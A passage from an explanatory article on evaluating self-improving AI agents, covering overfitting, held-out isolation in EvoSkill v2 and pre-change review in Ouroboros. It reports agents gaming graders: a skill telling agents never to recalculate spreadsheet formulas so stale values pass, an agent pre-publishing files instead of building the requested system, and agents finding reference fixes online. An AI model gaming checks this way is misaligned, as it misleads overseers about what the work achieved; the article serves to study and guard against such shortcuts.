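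The audit also missed problems. For two models on SWE-bench Verified, it found no shortcuts and counted the entire gain as possible real improvement. But both harnesses did worse than the original on held-out tasks. Luck in the selection could explain this, and it would not be visible in the code.

### Average gains that conceal losses

An agent's average score can rise even as the agent loses the ability to do some tasks. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied sixteen evolved agents, one for each combination of four search methods, two harnesses and two benchmarks. They ran each evolved agent, and the agent its search had started from, eight times on every task. All sixteen solved some tasks that the starting agent had never solved, but failed all eight times on some that it had solved.

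One agent for a benchmark of 97 bank customer-service tasks raised its average success rate from 27.4% to 32.6%, gaining 13 tasks and losing 10. Some of these changes must be due to chance. An agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, so two rounds of eight attempts with an unchanged agent would give different results for that task almost half the time. Lost tasks are therefore worth testing again, because the losses alone don't prove that the agent has become worse at them.

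The same agent's rise of 5.2 points came entirely from tasks that the search had used. Its success rate rose by about 7 points on the 50 training tasks and 8 points on the 20 validation tasks, but did not improve on the 27 test tasks. Ten of the sixteen agents did improve on test tasks. Results also varied by benchmark, with the number of tasks solved at least once falling for seven of the eight customer-service agents and rising for seven of the eight coding agents.

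*Beneath the Surface* uses these findings to design a new search method. The method achieved the highest average success rate in all four settings and lost between one and five tasks in each. But those findings included results on the same benchmarks' test tasks, so the tasks were no longer held out for the new method.

### Keeping held-out results from the optimiser

Huang, Nama and Alzubi (2026), in *EvoSkill v2*, use separate agents and machines to keep held-out results away from the search program. Their system improves skills, which are written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for them. It works as follows:

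1. The user supplies the tasks and a grader, the program that scores each attempt.
2. One agent assigns every task to the training, validation or test set, following the user's instructions. The assignment is then fixed.
3. A second agent attempts the training and validation tasks three times each.
4. A third agent, the evolver, receives the training attempts and their scores, and rewrites the skills. The software never copies validation or test attempts, or their scores, to the evolver's machine.
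5. After several rounds, the system tests the last set of skills on the test tasks.

The validation set stays unseen, and the researchers don't use its scores to choose among rounds either, so they can compare training and validation results to see how much the skills have overfitted. On SpreadsheetBench v2, in which an agent edits Excel workbooks, the number of training tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts rose from 10 to 36 out of 57 after two rewrites, while the number of validation tasks rose only from 5 to 10 out of 57. The final skills still helped on the test tasks, where the agent succeeded in 126 of 312 attempts, compared with 81 without any skills.

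Hiding the results for individual tasks may not be enough to prevent overfitting. Ding and colleagues gave one of their search programs only total validation scores, and concluded that validation signals of this kind do not reliably prevent it.

Even complete isolation would not have stopped an exploit by an earlier version of EvoSkill. A workbook stores each formula together with the value the spreadsheet program last calculated for it. The benchmark's grader compared these stored values with the correct ones without recalculating the formulas. The evolver wrote a skill with instructions for the agent to repair a formula's text but never recalculate it. An agent could then leave a stored value that passed the grader's check next to a formula that no longer produced that value.

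The same grader scores the training and the held-out tasks, so the exploit can raise both scores and leave no gap between them. Huang and colleagues now recalculate every formula before grading, and recommend checking a grader before the search begins. Reading the skill would also have been a good way to catch this exploit. The skill included a plain-language instruction never to recalculate a spreadsheet, which anyone who knows what spreadsheets are for would question.

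### Reviewing every change

In all these cases, people inspected the system after the agents had finished. Ouroboros, a coding agent that rewrites its own harness, by contrast has every change reviewed before it takes effect. According to *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026), the software first runs fixed checks and records a fingerprint of the proposed change. A panel of language models then reviews the change and can block it. Afterwards, the software checks the fingerprint again so that the agent cannot alter the change after the review. In one mode, another reviewer also examines how the change fits the whole program.

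One copy of Ouroboros ran for 161 days and made 1,522 reviewed attempts to change its own code. A panel of reviewers blocked 63.5% of recent attempts. The review therefore had a large effect on what entered the program, but the blocked changes may have been faulty or the panel may have been too strict. Finding out which would require testing a sample of blocked and accepted changes, or running a second copy without the panel.

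A review before each change can catch a hard-coded answer or an edit to a protected file while it is still easy to remove. Review is less suited to faults that appear only in use. For example, people who talked to the agent noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice, and the agent then traced the fault and added a guard against duplicates. Reviews can also fail to finish. Some of the agent's deeper self-reviews kept stopping with an error because the material was too long for the reviewing model.

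Reviewing the harness does not show what the agent will do with it. Razzhigaev and colleagues tested a fixed version of the harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it passed 387 of 445 attempts (86.97%). They then audited the transcripts and found that one success was a shortcut. The task was to build a system that publishes files from a code repository to a website, but the agent had put the files on the site beforehand without completing the system. The benchmark's test accepted this attempt, and counting it as a failure lowered the score only to 86.74%.

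Transcripts revealed a larger problem on SWE-bench Pro. The task names contain the identifier of the original fix, and both Ouroboros and OpenAI's Codex had found reference solutions through web searches or the project's history. Razzhigaev and colleagues removed every task where either agent had done this. The raw scores had supported a different conclusion about which agent was better, but on the remaining 655 tasks Ouroboros solved 58.2% and Codex 59.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

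Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that a panel of language-model reviewers can miss the same faults as the agent. As with other LLM judges, agreement within the panel is therefore not independent confirmation. One could measure the problem by planting known faults in proposed changes, including some that the agent had failed to notice, and counting how many the panel blocks.
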